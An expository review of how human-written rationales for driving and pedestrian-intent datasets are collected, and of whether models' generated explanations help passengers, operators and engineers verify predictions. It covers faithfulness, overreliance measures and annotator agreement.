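# Human-written rationales in driving and pedestrian-intent models, and whether generated explanations help people verify predictions

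## What the explanations are said to do, and how verification can be measured

Some models for self-driving cars produce a sentence of explanation with each prediction. Researchers train some of these models on *rationales*, which are reasons that people wrote or chose for traffic scenes, such as why a driver braked or why a pedestrian looked about to step into the road. The trained model then produces similar text, called a *generated explanation*, for scenes that no person has annotated. Researchers hope that learning reasons will improve the model's predictions and that people will find a prediction easier to check when it comes with a reason.

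*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 196 filmed encounters between cars and pedestrians, for which up to 24 people each recorded what they thought the pedestrian meant to do and why. When the researchers added those reasons to the training of their prediction model, its accuracy rose by about 1.4 percentage points. They write that the explanation module also "contributes to better human comprehension and verification", but they did not measure either effect, since nobody in their experiments read an explanation and then judged whether the prediction beside it was right. The only explanations they scored came from four general-purpose models, whose wording they compared with the annotators', and they published no such score for their own module.

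In their supplement, Jing and colleagues give the model's equations and more detail on the annotators, but they again report no test with readers. They train the module to output a string of numbers close to the one that encodes an annotator's reason. They describe no step that turns those numbers into a sentence, so it is unclear what a reader would see.

Developers of larger systems make similar promises. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA expects text-based reasoning to improve interpretability and make safety cross-checks possible while the car drives. A survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), calls the whole class of such models "more interpretable". Interpretability is a loose term. *Verification* is narrower and means that a person accepts right predictions and rejects wrong ones. Only measurements of people can show whether explanations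 help them do this.

### What the models output

When a woman steps off the kerb at a crosswalk without a traffic light as a car approaches, an *intent model* predicts what she means to do. Jing and colleagues' model takes half a second of video and outputs "crossing" or "not crossing". A further module predicts her positions over the next second and a half.

A driving model outputs what its own car should do. Hu and colleagues list several forms this output can take: a series of points for the car to pass through, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct commands to steering, throttle and brake. Earlier models produced such an output from camera images without generating text. A *driving VLA* (vision-language-action model) adds a language model, so it takes in images, generates text and outputs a planned path. One example, Alpamayo-R1, takes in images from several cameras and a record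 of the car's recent motion. It generates a short text about the scene and the decision, followed by 64 points at ten per second, or about six seconds of driving. At the crosswalk, the text might be "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", an example from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The points would then get closer together before the white stripes as the car slowed.

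Researchers usually score a path by its distance from another path. With $\hat p_t$ for the predicted position at step $t$ and $p_t$ for the recorded one, the average and final displacement errors over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert .$$

Suppose the human driver in the recording stopped for the woman but the model predicted that the car would keep moving, and the recorded and predicted positions are 0, 1, 3 and 8 metres apart at four successive moments. ADE is then 3 metres and FDE is 8. The same formulas apply to pedestrians' paths, for which Jing and colleagues report the errors in pixels of the video image. An average can hide a rare, large error, so *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) also counts the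 predictions that miss by more than a set tolerance.

Manalu and colleagues also use ADE and FDE to compare two paths from the same model, one from before and one from after they change its text or images. A large value means that the change moved the path, which could make it better or worse. If a researcher deletes the sentence about the pedestrian and the path doesn't change, both measures are zero, even if the path runs straight over the crosswalk.

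### Convincing, faithful and checkable text

The sentence about the pedestrian can be persuasive even if she had nothing to do with why the car slowed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Anyone who can see the woman will find the sentence plausible, but it is faithful only if her presence contributed to the slowdown. The model might instead slow for every set of white stripes, or because the car ahead did. Plausibility also doesn't depend on the prediction being correct, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit, so a convincing sentence can accompany a bad path.

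Training on rationales does not close this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, and conclude that plausibility dominates, with no guarantee of faithfulness. This happens because training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would have written, and that person had no access to the model's workings. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), who collected an early dataset of written driving reasons for *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, concede that nobody can obtain a human account of what the vehicle's controller was computing, and that even their human reasons came from onlookers, not the drivers.

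Kim and colleagues also distinguish explanations by their origin. An *introspective* explanation draws on the system's internal state. At the crosswalk, the text generator would receive the image regions that the controller gave weight to, and the explanation could mention the woman because she stood in one of them. A *rationalization*, which is machine-generated, unlike a rationale as defined above, justifies the behaviour afterwards. A generator takes the video and the fact that the car slowed, and supplies a reason that fits. The wording may be the same in both cases. Kim and colleagues think a rationalization can help people accept the car but does less to help them anticipate what it will do.

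A driving VLA generates its text before its path, but this order alone is little evidence that the text reflects how the model chose the path. In OmniDrive, a model that Manalu and colleagues considered but did not test, the component that plans the path does not depend on the generated reasoning. Since researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, they test faithfulness indirectly, for example by editing the text and checking whether the path changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions of such tests can vary with the task and the model.

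Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not help anyone verify a prediction. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that when a person decides a single case with a machine's advice, an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant, and its value depends on whether it lets the person establish that the answer is correct. In one of their examples, a program answers that a maze has a way out. A person can check this only by solving the maze, unless the program also highlights the route, which takes moments to trace.

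The crosswalk sentence is somewhat like the highlighted route. It names an object in a place, so a person looking through the windscreen can confirm or refute it at a glance. A rationalization could help in the same way if it pointed to the right spot. A faithful report that the model reacts to white stripes would not help a passenger judge whether this woman is going to cross, though an engineer would very much want to know that. Some explanations take more than a glance to check. To verify "The road is clear," the reader has to search the whole scene. "She will wait, because she is looking at her phone" combines a fact the reader can check with a forecast that nobody can check until she moves.

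### Who might do the checking

In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) sort the people who might want an explanation by role. They do not say how long people in each role have to use the explanation, but the crosswalk example suggests a rough answer.

A passenger can see the road and judge the car's prediction, but has no driving duties and can do little about it. A supervising driver has the same view and can brake, but would do better to watch the road than listen to the spoken explanation. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 30 metres to the crosswalk in just over two seconds, and a voice speaking at 150 words a minute takes more than four seconds to say the sentence about the pedestrian.

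Omeiza and colleagues' list does not include remote operators, who have since become part of commercial robotaxi service. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any given time in February 2026, according to its own account, *Advice, Not Control*. They oversee some 3,000 cars, according to the Axios article *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and operator at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels two to three and a half metres in that time. The delay is probably a smaller handicap than the operator's dependence on what the car transmits. Glare that hides the woman from the model's cameras may also hide her from the operator, whereas a passenger would have an independent view.

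Engineers work from recordings, so they have hours to study a prediction and can play the video forward to see whether the pedestrian crossed. An accident investigator also has time, but depends on what the vehicle stored. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a case devised for the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing alone and nobody sees it happen. A generated explanation would then be part of the evidence, and a convincing but unfaithful one could mislead the investigator. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads a machine's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

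### Two acceptance rates

An experiment can measure how well any of these people verify predictions by recording the share of right predictions they accept and the share of wrong predictions they accept. A perfect verifier accepts 100% of the right predictions and 0% of the wrong ones, while someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both. Accepting a wrong prediction is called *overreliance*. Rejecting a right one, for instance by braking hard when the car was about to stop anyway, is called *underreliance*.

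A hypothetical example shows why both rates are needed. A model predicts whether pedestrians will cross and is right in 80 of 100 cases. One person judges the predictions without explanations, then judges a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 70 (87.5%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
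| Wrong predictions caught (of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| All predictions accepted (of 100) | 82 | 96 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 78 | 80 |

Correct judgements rise from 78 to 80, but the person now catches two errors instead of eight. Accepting all 100 predictions without checking any would also score 80. A researcher who reported only the rise in correct judgements would wrongly conclude that the explanations helped. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, using a model that is right 90% of the time, so that accepting every prediction scores 90%.

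The apparent gain depends on the mix of cases. Write $p$ for the share of predictions that are right, $a$ for the acceptance rate on right predictions and $b$ for the rate on wrong ones. The share of correct judgements is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

In the example the explanations raise $a$ by 10 points and $b$ by 30, so they raise overall accuracy only if $p$ is above 0.75. If the same person, with the same $a$ and $b$ as before, judges harder scenes in which the model is right half the time, they are correct about 64 times in 100 without explanations and about 54 with them. Zhu and colleagues remove this dependence on $p$ by giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Their measure also splits each group by whether the rater had judged the answer correctly before seeing any justification, and averages the four results, so that an explanation gets no extra credit for cases that were already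 easy.

Trust ratings would not reveal the problem either. The person in the example agrees with the model 96 times instead of 82, and could truthfully report more trust in the system and more satisfaction with it. A rating given at the end of a session does not distinguish the 18 wrong predictions they accepted from the 78 correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, having already excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the 22, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. These two errors also have different consequences at the crosswalk, where rejecting a correct prediction means a needless stop and accepting a wrong "not crossing" may mean a collision.

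A person who accepts the prediction "crossing" may already have thought so, so acceptance alone does not show reliance on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes common measures for counting such agreement as reliance. To avoid this ambiguity, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants give their own answer first, then see the AI's answer and choose whether to revise. A driver two seconds from a crosswalk cannot do that, so experiments in moving traffic have to compare people who get explanations with people who do not.

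Both rates also require knowing which predictions were right. For a planned path, a researcher has to decide how many metres of displacement make a prediction wrong. For intent, no recording can show what the woman meant to do. Jing and colleagues count a prediction as right when it matches the view of most of their annotators, whatever the pedestrian did next. A person who rejects such a prediction may just be agreeing with the minority of annotators.

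## How people write reasons for traffic scenes

A recording of a drive can show a car slowing and a woman at the kerb, but not why the driver braked, so researchers have to ask people for reasons. They have asked onlookers, drivers and professional annotators, some of whom wrote or spoke freely while others ticked boxes. Some answered before they knew what would happen next, and others after watching the ending or reading it on a label. These choices affect what a model can learn from the reasons and how much anyone should trust them.

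### Onlookers writing in their own words

Kim and colleagues built their 2018 dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), from dashboard-camera videos of ordinary people driving, each about 40 seconds long. They hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept those who knew American driving rules and passed a qualification test. Each annotator imagined being a driving instructor and, whenever the driver did something new, marked when the action began and ended. The annotator then wrote what the car was doing in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). In early trials, annotators had understood the task better with separate boxes.

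BDD-X contains more than 26,000 actions with reasons, from 6,984 videos. *X-Blocks* (2026), a later analysis of their wording, reports that an action and its reason average 13.8 words together. Most of the reasons are about traffic and signals. The word "light" occurs 6,116 times in the reasons and "pedestrian" only 649 times, so a model trained on BDD-X gets far fewer examples involving pedestrians than traffic lights. Some reasons are very specific, though. One annotator wrote that a car pulled over to the left to avoid a large pothole, and another that a driver slowed beside a row of parked cars because there was nowhere to park.

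*X-Blocks* treats these texts as "a realistic proxy" for the commentary that driving instructors give. But BDD-X annotators see only the view through the windscreen, so they can't check the mirrors and don't know where the driver is going. Kim and colleagues argue that the visible evidence makes up for much of this. In their example, a right-turn sign explains why a driver turned right, even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking. The argument is convincing when a driver stops at a red light, but less so for a turn, because people mostly turn right to reach their destination, which the annotator can't see.

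### Drivers speaking for themselves

Researchers can also ask the driver, although Kim and colleagues doubted that anyone could get drivers to justify all their actions. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) asked one advanced driving instructor to think aloud while driving a research car in London, a training technique known as commentary driving. They then analysed three hours of video, in which he stopped 87 times and changed lanes 60 times.

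The driver usually began by describing what he could see, up to the farthest point of clear road, and when there was a lot to see he picked out what mattered. Next he said what he planned to do, sometimes citing the road rule that applied. Once the car was moving steadily again, he made general remarks, for instance about unusual buildings or people on the pavement.

Someone watching the dashboard video could not have given many of the instructor's reasons. He held back from one gap because his vehicle was large, and said he might have gone for it in a little sports car. He explained where he would have ended up if he had tried to pass a bus. Early in the ride he said which lane he preferred, and some of his later lane changes simply took him back to it. An onlooker asked to explain one of those changes would probably attribute it to something visible in the video.

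The instructor's commentary is also an imperfect record of his reasons. He sometimes announced a plan during the manoeuvre or after it, when he may have been justifying what he had already done. Omeiza and colleagues also warn that experts can find their own actions hard to explain, citing work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how people report their own mental processes. Hard braking presumably leaves no time for commentary. The researchers tagged the road users that had influenced the car and generated the reference explanations from those tags, rather than training their model on the instructor's words. They mainly borrowed his order of presentation, which put the observation before the plan.

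*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected drivers' own reasons on a larger scale. Thirty-five experienced drivers and driving instructors explained 2,050 events on Australian public roads, in the car, after the drive or both. The researchers then labelled words by whether they reported what the driver perceived, how the driver understood it or what the driver expected to happen. At the crosswalk from the previous section, "she is looking at her phone" would be perception, "she hasn't noticed me" comprehension and "she may step out" projection. These labels separate facts a passenger can check from forecasts. The drawback is the dataset's size; BDD-X has about 13 times as many reasons.

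### Judging a pedestrian frame by frame

The reasons in PSI, the dataset from Jing and colleagues, concern a pedestrian's intent and come from people who were neither the pedestrian nor the driver in the scene. For the first release, the researchers searched 1.4 million miles of driving from an earlier study that had recorded 110 drivers for a year. They looked for moments when the car and a pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. They chose 110 such encounters, all away from intersections, and the current version has 196.

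The video pauses at the first frame showing the pedestrian, who is marked with a red arrow. The annotator answers "cross", "not cross" or "not sure" to whether this person means to cross in front of the car, and writes a short reason. They then move forward frame by frame, marking each frame where their judgement changes and writing down why. Someone watching a woman at a crosswalk might begin with "not sure, she is standing at the kerb" and switch to "cross" when she looks at the car and starts walking. Prompts direct annotators' attention to five kinds of factor. For the first release, 24 people each judged all 110 encounters and wrote 5,473 reasons in total. The current version includes judgements from 74 people, with 10 to 24 judging each video.

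Jing and colleagues deliberately recruited a varied group of people, aged 19 to 77 and spread evenly over three age bands. They drove between about 5,000 and more than 15,000 miles a year. All held American licences, and the researchers acknowledge that the participants' judgements may not apply in other countries.

Because several people judged every frame, PSI shows how much they disagreed. The disagreement score for a frame is one minus the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer. If 10 of 24 people say "cross", 8 say "not cross" and 6 are not sure, disagreement is 14 out of 24, or 58%. A score above 50% means that no answer had the support of even half the group. Jing and colleagues report that in the first release, average disagreement stayed below 20% in more than 95% of the encounters, but rose above 50% at some moment in more than 70%. People usually agree about a pedestrian,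 but brief disagreements are too common for a model's developers to treat them as oddities.

These figures measure agreement on answers, not on the reasons for them. Two people who both answer "cross" count as agreeing even if their reasons are unrelated, such as one noticing eye contact and the other noticing a foot on the road.

Jing and colleagues preserve this disagreement in their data but suppress much of it when they train their model. According to their supplement, they reduce the weight of each case in proportion to the number of people who dissent from the majority, so that situations that confuse people interfere less with training. A case in which 10 of 24 people dissent counts for 58% of a unanimous one. When they train the model to produce reasons, they also use the dissenters' answers as negative examples, which moves its output away from what those people wrote. Suppose 14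 annotators think the woman will wait, and 10 think she will cross because she hasn't looked up from her phone. A passenger trying to catch a wrong "not crossing" prediction would want to know about the phone, but this training makes the model less likely to mention it.

Jing and colleagues defend using drivers' estimates of a pedestrian's intention instead of the actual intention. They argue that drivers respond to what they think pedestrians want, and pedestrians respond to drivers in turn. The estimates are a reasonable target for a model that has to behave as other road users expect. Using them also means that the reasons explain why a driver would think a pedestrian is about to cross. The pedestrians were not asked for their own reasons, which might be quite different.

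### Picking reasons from a list

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced free text with a short list of reasons. They argued that only a few things on a road can force a car to act, so the list should cover nearly everything, and developers can add rare cases, such as a broken tree limb, when they come up. Choosing among labels is easier for a model to learn than composing sentences and takes less data.

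Xu and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets for their dataset, BDD-OIA. The workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn or change lanes to the left, and the same to the right) and ticked reasons from a list of 21, such as "Traffic light is green", "Road is clear" and "Solid line on the left". More than one action could be right. Xu and colleagues point out that a driver who goes straight on has only shown that they wanted to, and that a turn may have been just as possible. BDD-OIA's reasons therefore explain what the road allowed rather than what a particular driver did, as BDD-X's do.

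Some of the labels are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that the reasons for turns and lane changes explain why the action is *not* possible, but their list includes "Traffic light allows". They also count a rider as an obstacle 5,255 times, a car 233 times and a person 163 times. These proportions are strange for city traffic, and the rows for riders and cars may be swapped in the published table.

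Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, also prefer a list of reasons, because free text like BDD-X's cannot tie an action to a specific explanation that recurs across videos. For their dataset, DAAD-X, annotators watched 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds and explained the driver's manoeuvre in each with one or more of 17 reasons. They also chose one of 15 labels for where the driver was looking, which an eye tracker had recorded. The gaze labels are the only part of these onlooker datasets that comes directly from the driver, but they record a direction ("gaze is mostly towards front right side"), and a driver may look at something that isn't a reason for the manoeuvre.

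The most common of the 17 reasons, used 199 times, is "a left turn coming ahead". When given to explain why someone turned left, it nearly repeats the action. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) classes such statements as descriptions and gives the example of a car that stopped "because it ground to a halt". A model that learned this reason could be right every time without giving a passenger anything to check.

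Khindkar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) used the most restrictive method to build PIE++, the dataset described in *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* They started from an existing dataset, PIE, in which other people had judged whether each of 1,842 pedestrians intended to cross. Khindkar and colleagues drew up a list of reasons from a user survey, refined it by going through much of the footage, and added some unusual cases, such as a pedestrian who ignores the car. They then gave five professional annotators the videos, the intent labels, and notes on whether each pedestrian was looking, walking or standing. The annotators could watch each video as often as they liked, and they ticked every reason that seemed to apply. The list had 14 reasons for pedestrians labeled "crossing" and three for those labeled "not crossing", plus an "other" option.

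Eight of the 14 crossing reasons begin with the word "waiting", as in "Waiting for the signal to turn red", because PIE defines intent as a person's general plan to cross the road. PSI defines it as the intent to cross in front of this particular car. If the woman at the crosswalk stands still and lets the car go by, she may count as "crossing" in PIE++ and "not cross" in PSI. A model trained on one dataset and tested on the other could score lower just because the definitions differ.

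### What free text and fixed lists each lose

A model trained on a fixed list of reasons can only output reasons from that list. If a tree limb falls into the road, a model trained on BDD-OIA can output "Obstacle: others", and the passenger then has to search the road for the obstacle. A BDD-X annotator would have written "tree", just as one wrote "pothole".

Lists have an advantage for verification when their entries name objects. A person can confirm "Traffic light is green" at a glance. The PIE++ list is less helpful. A person can see whether a signal is red or whether the pedestrian is standing in a group, but "Waiting for a safe passage to cross" is an interpretation that fits almost anyone at a kerb, so a passenger who doubted the prediction would learn nothing from it.

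Researchers also tend to turn free text into a list when they need something to score. For PSI's first release, Jing and colleagues cut the annotators' sentences into segments, used a language model to convert each segment into numbers, and grouped similar segments automatically. Each reason then became a row of yes-or-no labels, one for each group. One of their printed examples is "pedestrian has time to cross before driver arrive?" The annotator seems to have been unsure, which a yes-or-no label can't represent.

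### Whether agreement makes the reasons true

The collection methods differ most in how much agreement their authors report, and the figures are not comparable.

| | What the annotator knew | Form of the reason | Check on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | The whole clip, with rewinding | Free text in two boxes | Word overlap between two annotators on 998 videos |
| Commentary driving | The road so far | Speech | None, with one speaker |
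| PSI | The frames so far, on the first viewing | Free text with prompts | Votes on intent, not on reasons |
| BDD-OIA | A five-second clip | 21 listed reasons | None reported |
| DAAD-X | The whole clip | 17 listed reasons and 15 gaze labels | Under 1% of videos corrected |
| PIE++ | The whole video and the intent label | 17 listed reasons and "other" | ICC of 0.98 |

The PIE++ figure looks by far the best. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all the variation in a set of ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, as opposed to differences between the raters:

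$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the raters agree on everything. Khindkar and colleagues don't state which form of it they used. If 0.98 describes the average of the five annotators, the value for a single annotator is about 0.91, which is still very high. They also report that nobody chose "other", and conclude that the list was sufficient.

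The annotators could have reached such a figure without working out why anyone crossed. Suppose the five annotators had read only the intent label and had never watched a video. PIE++ contains 4,950 reasons for 1,410 crossing pedestrians and 657 for the 432 others, an average of about 3.5 out of 14 possible reasons for each crossing pedestrian and 1.5 out of 3 for each of the others. If the annotators had ticked reasons at random at those rates, choosing only from those that matched the label, the ICC over all pairs of pedestrian and reason would be about 0.12 for one annotator and 0.41 for the average of five, by a rough calculation. So they can't have been ticking at random. But if they had all ticked the same four reasons for everyone labelled "crossing" and the same single reason for everyone else, the ICC would be exactly 1.

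The real annotators presumably did watch, and their behaviour lies somewhere between those extremes. Overlap between entries would also have raised the figure. If traffic is fast, an annotator could reasonably tick "Waiting since the vehicle speed is high", "Waiting for vehicles to slow down" and "Waiting for a safe passage to cross", so five people who agree on the single fact that traffic is fast could agree on three reasons.

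Kim and colleagues ran a comparison on BDD-X that would settle much of this if repeated on PIE++. They had two people annotate each of 998 videos and scored how closely their wording matched with CIDEr, a measure of shared phrases that gives more weight to rare ones. When the two had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97, against 28 for randomly paired reasons. For the 165 stretches where both had described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201. But a reason taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 137. "Because the light is red" is a good guess for any stop, even one the guesser hasn't seen, so only the gap between 137 and 201 is evidence that the annotators were responding to the particular scene.

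The equivalent test for PIE++ would compare two annotators' ticks for different pedestrians with the same intent label. If those ticks agreed nearly as well as ticks for the same pedestrian, the 0.98 agreement would mostly reflect the menu of reasons. Khindkar and colleagues report no such comparison. Five viewers later approved almost all of the reasons, but they, like the annotators, could see the intent label.

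It is also a little hard to believe that no annotator needed "other". If all five annotators covered all 1,842 pedestrians, they had more than 9,000 chances to choose it. BDD-X annotators, who could write freely, used 1,668 different words for their reasons in the training videos alone. Experienced annotators with a long queue may always find a listed option close enough, especially when the list includes one as broad as "Pedestrians doing their work on road-side".

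The DAAD-X figure has a similar weakness. Karuppasamy and colleagues had annotators select "the most obvious" reasons first, settled ambiguous cases by the votes and comments of ten people, and passed the labels around three times for checking. They then found wrong labels in under 1% of the videos. This is the correction rate after a procedure designed to produce consensus, so it does not measure how often two people would have chosen the same reasons independently.

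Even if PIE++ passed the comparison and its annotators did agree about each pedestrian, they could all be wrong, since they all inferred the reasons from the same video. Khindkar and colleagues say they measured agreement because they had no true reasons to compare against. PSI's messier figures are easier to trust in one respect. Its annotators answered one frame at a time without a label to follow, so when most of them agree on a pedestrian's intent, they at least reached that judgment separately.

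### What hindsight does to a reason

An annotator who has watched a clip to the end knows which details turned out to matter, and may explain an action by something that happened after it. Imagine a BDD-X clip in which the driver slows ten seconds in because the car ahead has braked, and a woman steps onto the crosswalk two seconds later. After watching the whole clip, the annotator rewinds to mark the action and writes "because a pedestrian is crossing", which is plausible but wrong. A second annotator might well write the same thing, in which case a check on agreement would not reveal the error.

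A model in a moving car has only the frames up to the present. If many of its training labels explain an action by naming something that appeared only after the action began, the model learns to mention people crossing when the car slows down, whether or not the frames contain evidence that anyone is about to cross. Kim and colleagues do not say how often their annotators wrote such labels. Comparing the marked start of each action with the moment the named object comes into view would show this.

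PIE++ has a more direct problem, because its annotators were given the intent label before they chose a reason. If the original judges mistook a man chatting at the roadside for someone waiting to cross, the annotators had to pick a reason for him to cross from the list. Each reason on the list belongs to only one of the two labels, so a reason can never conflict with its label, and anyone who knows the reason also knows the label. This matters when researchers claim that learning reasons improves the prediction of intent.

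A mismatch between a prediction and its reason could also warn a passenger that something is wrong, as when a model predicts "crossing" but gives the reason "she is talking to a friend with her back to the road". But a model trained only on reasons that fit their labels is likely to produce reasons that fit its predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

PSI's method avoids most of this on the first viewing, because annotators commit to a judgement and a reason before moving on. They then watch the same video again to record the driving decision, when they already know how the encounter ended. Even on the first viewing, they have advantages over a driver, because a red arrow marks the person to watch and they can study a single frame for as long as they want. Their reasons may therefore include details, such as a turn of the head, that a driver would have missed at 50 km/h.

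Reasons that drivers give while driving are least affected by hindsight, provided that they speak before acting. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues could test how much difference hindsight makes by comparing the two accounts of any events in their dataset that a driver explained both in the car and after the drive. The comparison would show what the driver added or left out once the outcome was known.

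### Why no annotator can report a model's reasons

Better collection methods would not let annotators see how the model works. Even a complete and accurate account from every driver would explain only why those drivers braked.

Showing annotators a car that the model itself was driving would not help, because they would again be onlookers, and people explain a machine's driving much as they explain a person's. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people watch short scenes with several vehicles and explain in their own words what a blue car did. Participants referred to the car's mental states, such as what it wanted or believed, as often when it was self-driving as when it had a human driver. These references evidently come from the observer's usual way of making sense of behaviour, so they can't be evidence of what the software computed.

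The wording of the question also affected the kind of explanation people gave. Gyevnar and colleagues asked some participants how the car "was influenced" to act as it did, which encouraged them to give causes, such as a slow vehicle ahead. They asked others why the car took those actions "to reach its goal", which encouraged answers about purpose. When 382 other people rated the explanations, how strongly an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose best predicted a high rating. Readers are therefore likely to favor an annotation saying that the car "wants to let the pedestrian go first", and a model trained on such sentences will produce more of them.

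Xu and colleagues write that training on listed reasons "exposes the classifier to the causality" between a red light and slowing down. The classifier is trained on action and reason labels that a worker ticked for the same clip. It can learn to output both without using the light to choose the action, for example by recognizing an intersection full of stopped cars and producing "stop" and "traffic light" together. Kim and colleagues' introspective explanations tie the text more closely to the controller, but the generator still learns from sentences written by onlookers. If the controller slows because of a crosswalk's white stripes and the annotator wrote "because a pedestrian is crossing", training rewards the generator for mentioning the pedestrian.

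## Reasons written to a causal template or drafted by machines

NVIDIA gave up free text when it collected reasons for its driving model, because of hindsight and several other faults. *Alpamayo-R1*, the company's paper, includes examples from earlier datasets. Some advise the driver to "be cautious" without naming a manoeuvre. Others cite sunny weather or a wide road as if it had caused the car's behaviour, or refer to events that had not happened yet. People are not responsible for all of these faults, since some of the examples come from CoVLA, a dataset whose makers had already automated part of the writing.

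NVIDIA replaced free text with a template called "chain of causation". Each reason has to explain one decision, made at one moment, in terms of things visible before that moment. Partly because of cost, most of the reasons in the resulting dataset are machine-generated.

### How annotators fill in the template

Software rules select clips in which the driver reacts to something or prepares to. Each clip then gets a key frame, which for most reactions falls half a second before the car starts to slow or move sideways. When the driver is only preparing, for instance by waiting for a gap, annotators mark a range of frames instead. These preparatory clips include some in which a pedestrian wants to cross but the car keeps going, so the dataset also contains reasons for not yielding.

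The annotator then watches the two seconds before the key frame and marks everything that might influence the driver. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests seven categories, including road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the car's planned route, and annotators can add others. For a pedestrian, they note position, movement and whether the next move is uncertain.

The annotator looks at the following six seconds only after marking these factors. If the driving was illegal or unsafe, they discard the clip. Otherwise they identify the first decision after the key frame, choosing at most one of seven speed decisions (such as "Yield") and one of eight steering decisions (such as "Lane change"). Finally they write a reason for the decision, citing only the factors they marked earlier and the route or a traffic rule where one applies.

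This order excludes anything that first appears after the key frame, but the outcome can still influence which reason the annotator gives. Suppose the woman at the kerb and a speed bump are both visible in the first two seconds. If the later video shows the car rolling over the bump while she stays where she is, the annotator will probably cite the bump. A model in a moving car has to choose between the two without seeing what happens next. Anyone who knows how key frames are chosen can also tell from one that the car is about to do something, but Alpamayo-R1 generates a reason for every input, including the many moments when nothing is about to change.

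The template removes one handicap of the BDD-X onlookers, who could not tell where the driver was going. NVIDIA's annotators can cite the route, and they see plots of speed, steering and turn signals. But they are still onlookers, and marking an object before the decision shows only that it was present early enough to have caused the decision.

Discarding unsafe clips also makes the human-labelled data less useful for verification, because every reason in it accompanies acceptable driving and none explains a mistake. A passenger most needs a useful explanation when the car is about to make a mistake.

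### One scene in three forms

Imagine a woman standing at the right-hand kerb of a crosswalk, facing the road. The car begins to slow. Two seconds later she steps out, and a boy runs from behind a parked van to join her.

An annotator who has seen the whole clip might write, "The car slows because a woman and a boy are crossing." An annotator using a fixed list like BDD-OIA's would tick the entry for a person as an obstacle. Under the causal template, the reason would be something like "Yield to the pedestrian waiting at the right-hand kerb of the crosswalk." Readers could check different things depending on which kind of text a model learned to produce.

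| Form | A passenger, as the car starts to slow | An engineer, from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Sees the woman, looks in vain for the boy, and finds nobody crossing yet | Finds both people, but has to compare times to discover that the boy came too late to matter |
| Fixed list | Can confirm that there is a person, but not which one the text means | Can confirm that someone was near the car's path |
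| Causal template | Can find the woman in the stated place and feel whether the car is yielding | Can confirm that she was visible before the car slowed, and compare "yield" with the path |

The template does best here because it gives a place and a manoeuvre, but none of the three would let anyone check that the woman was the reason.

The template also has gaps. NVIDIA's clip categories include cars that back away from danger, but its 15 decisions do not include reversing.

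### How many of the reasons people wrote

A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors re-examine 10 to 20% of them, chosen according to the first annotator's performance. They send back reasons that are circular or omit a necessary condition. They also prefer the immediate cause. If a car is waiting further back in a queue, the preferred reason is the stopped car ahead, not the red light. This suits a passenger who may not be able to see the light.

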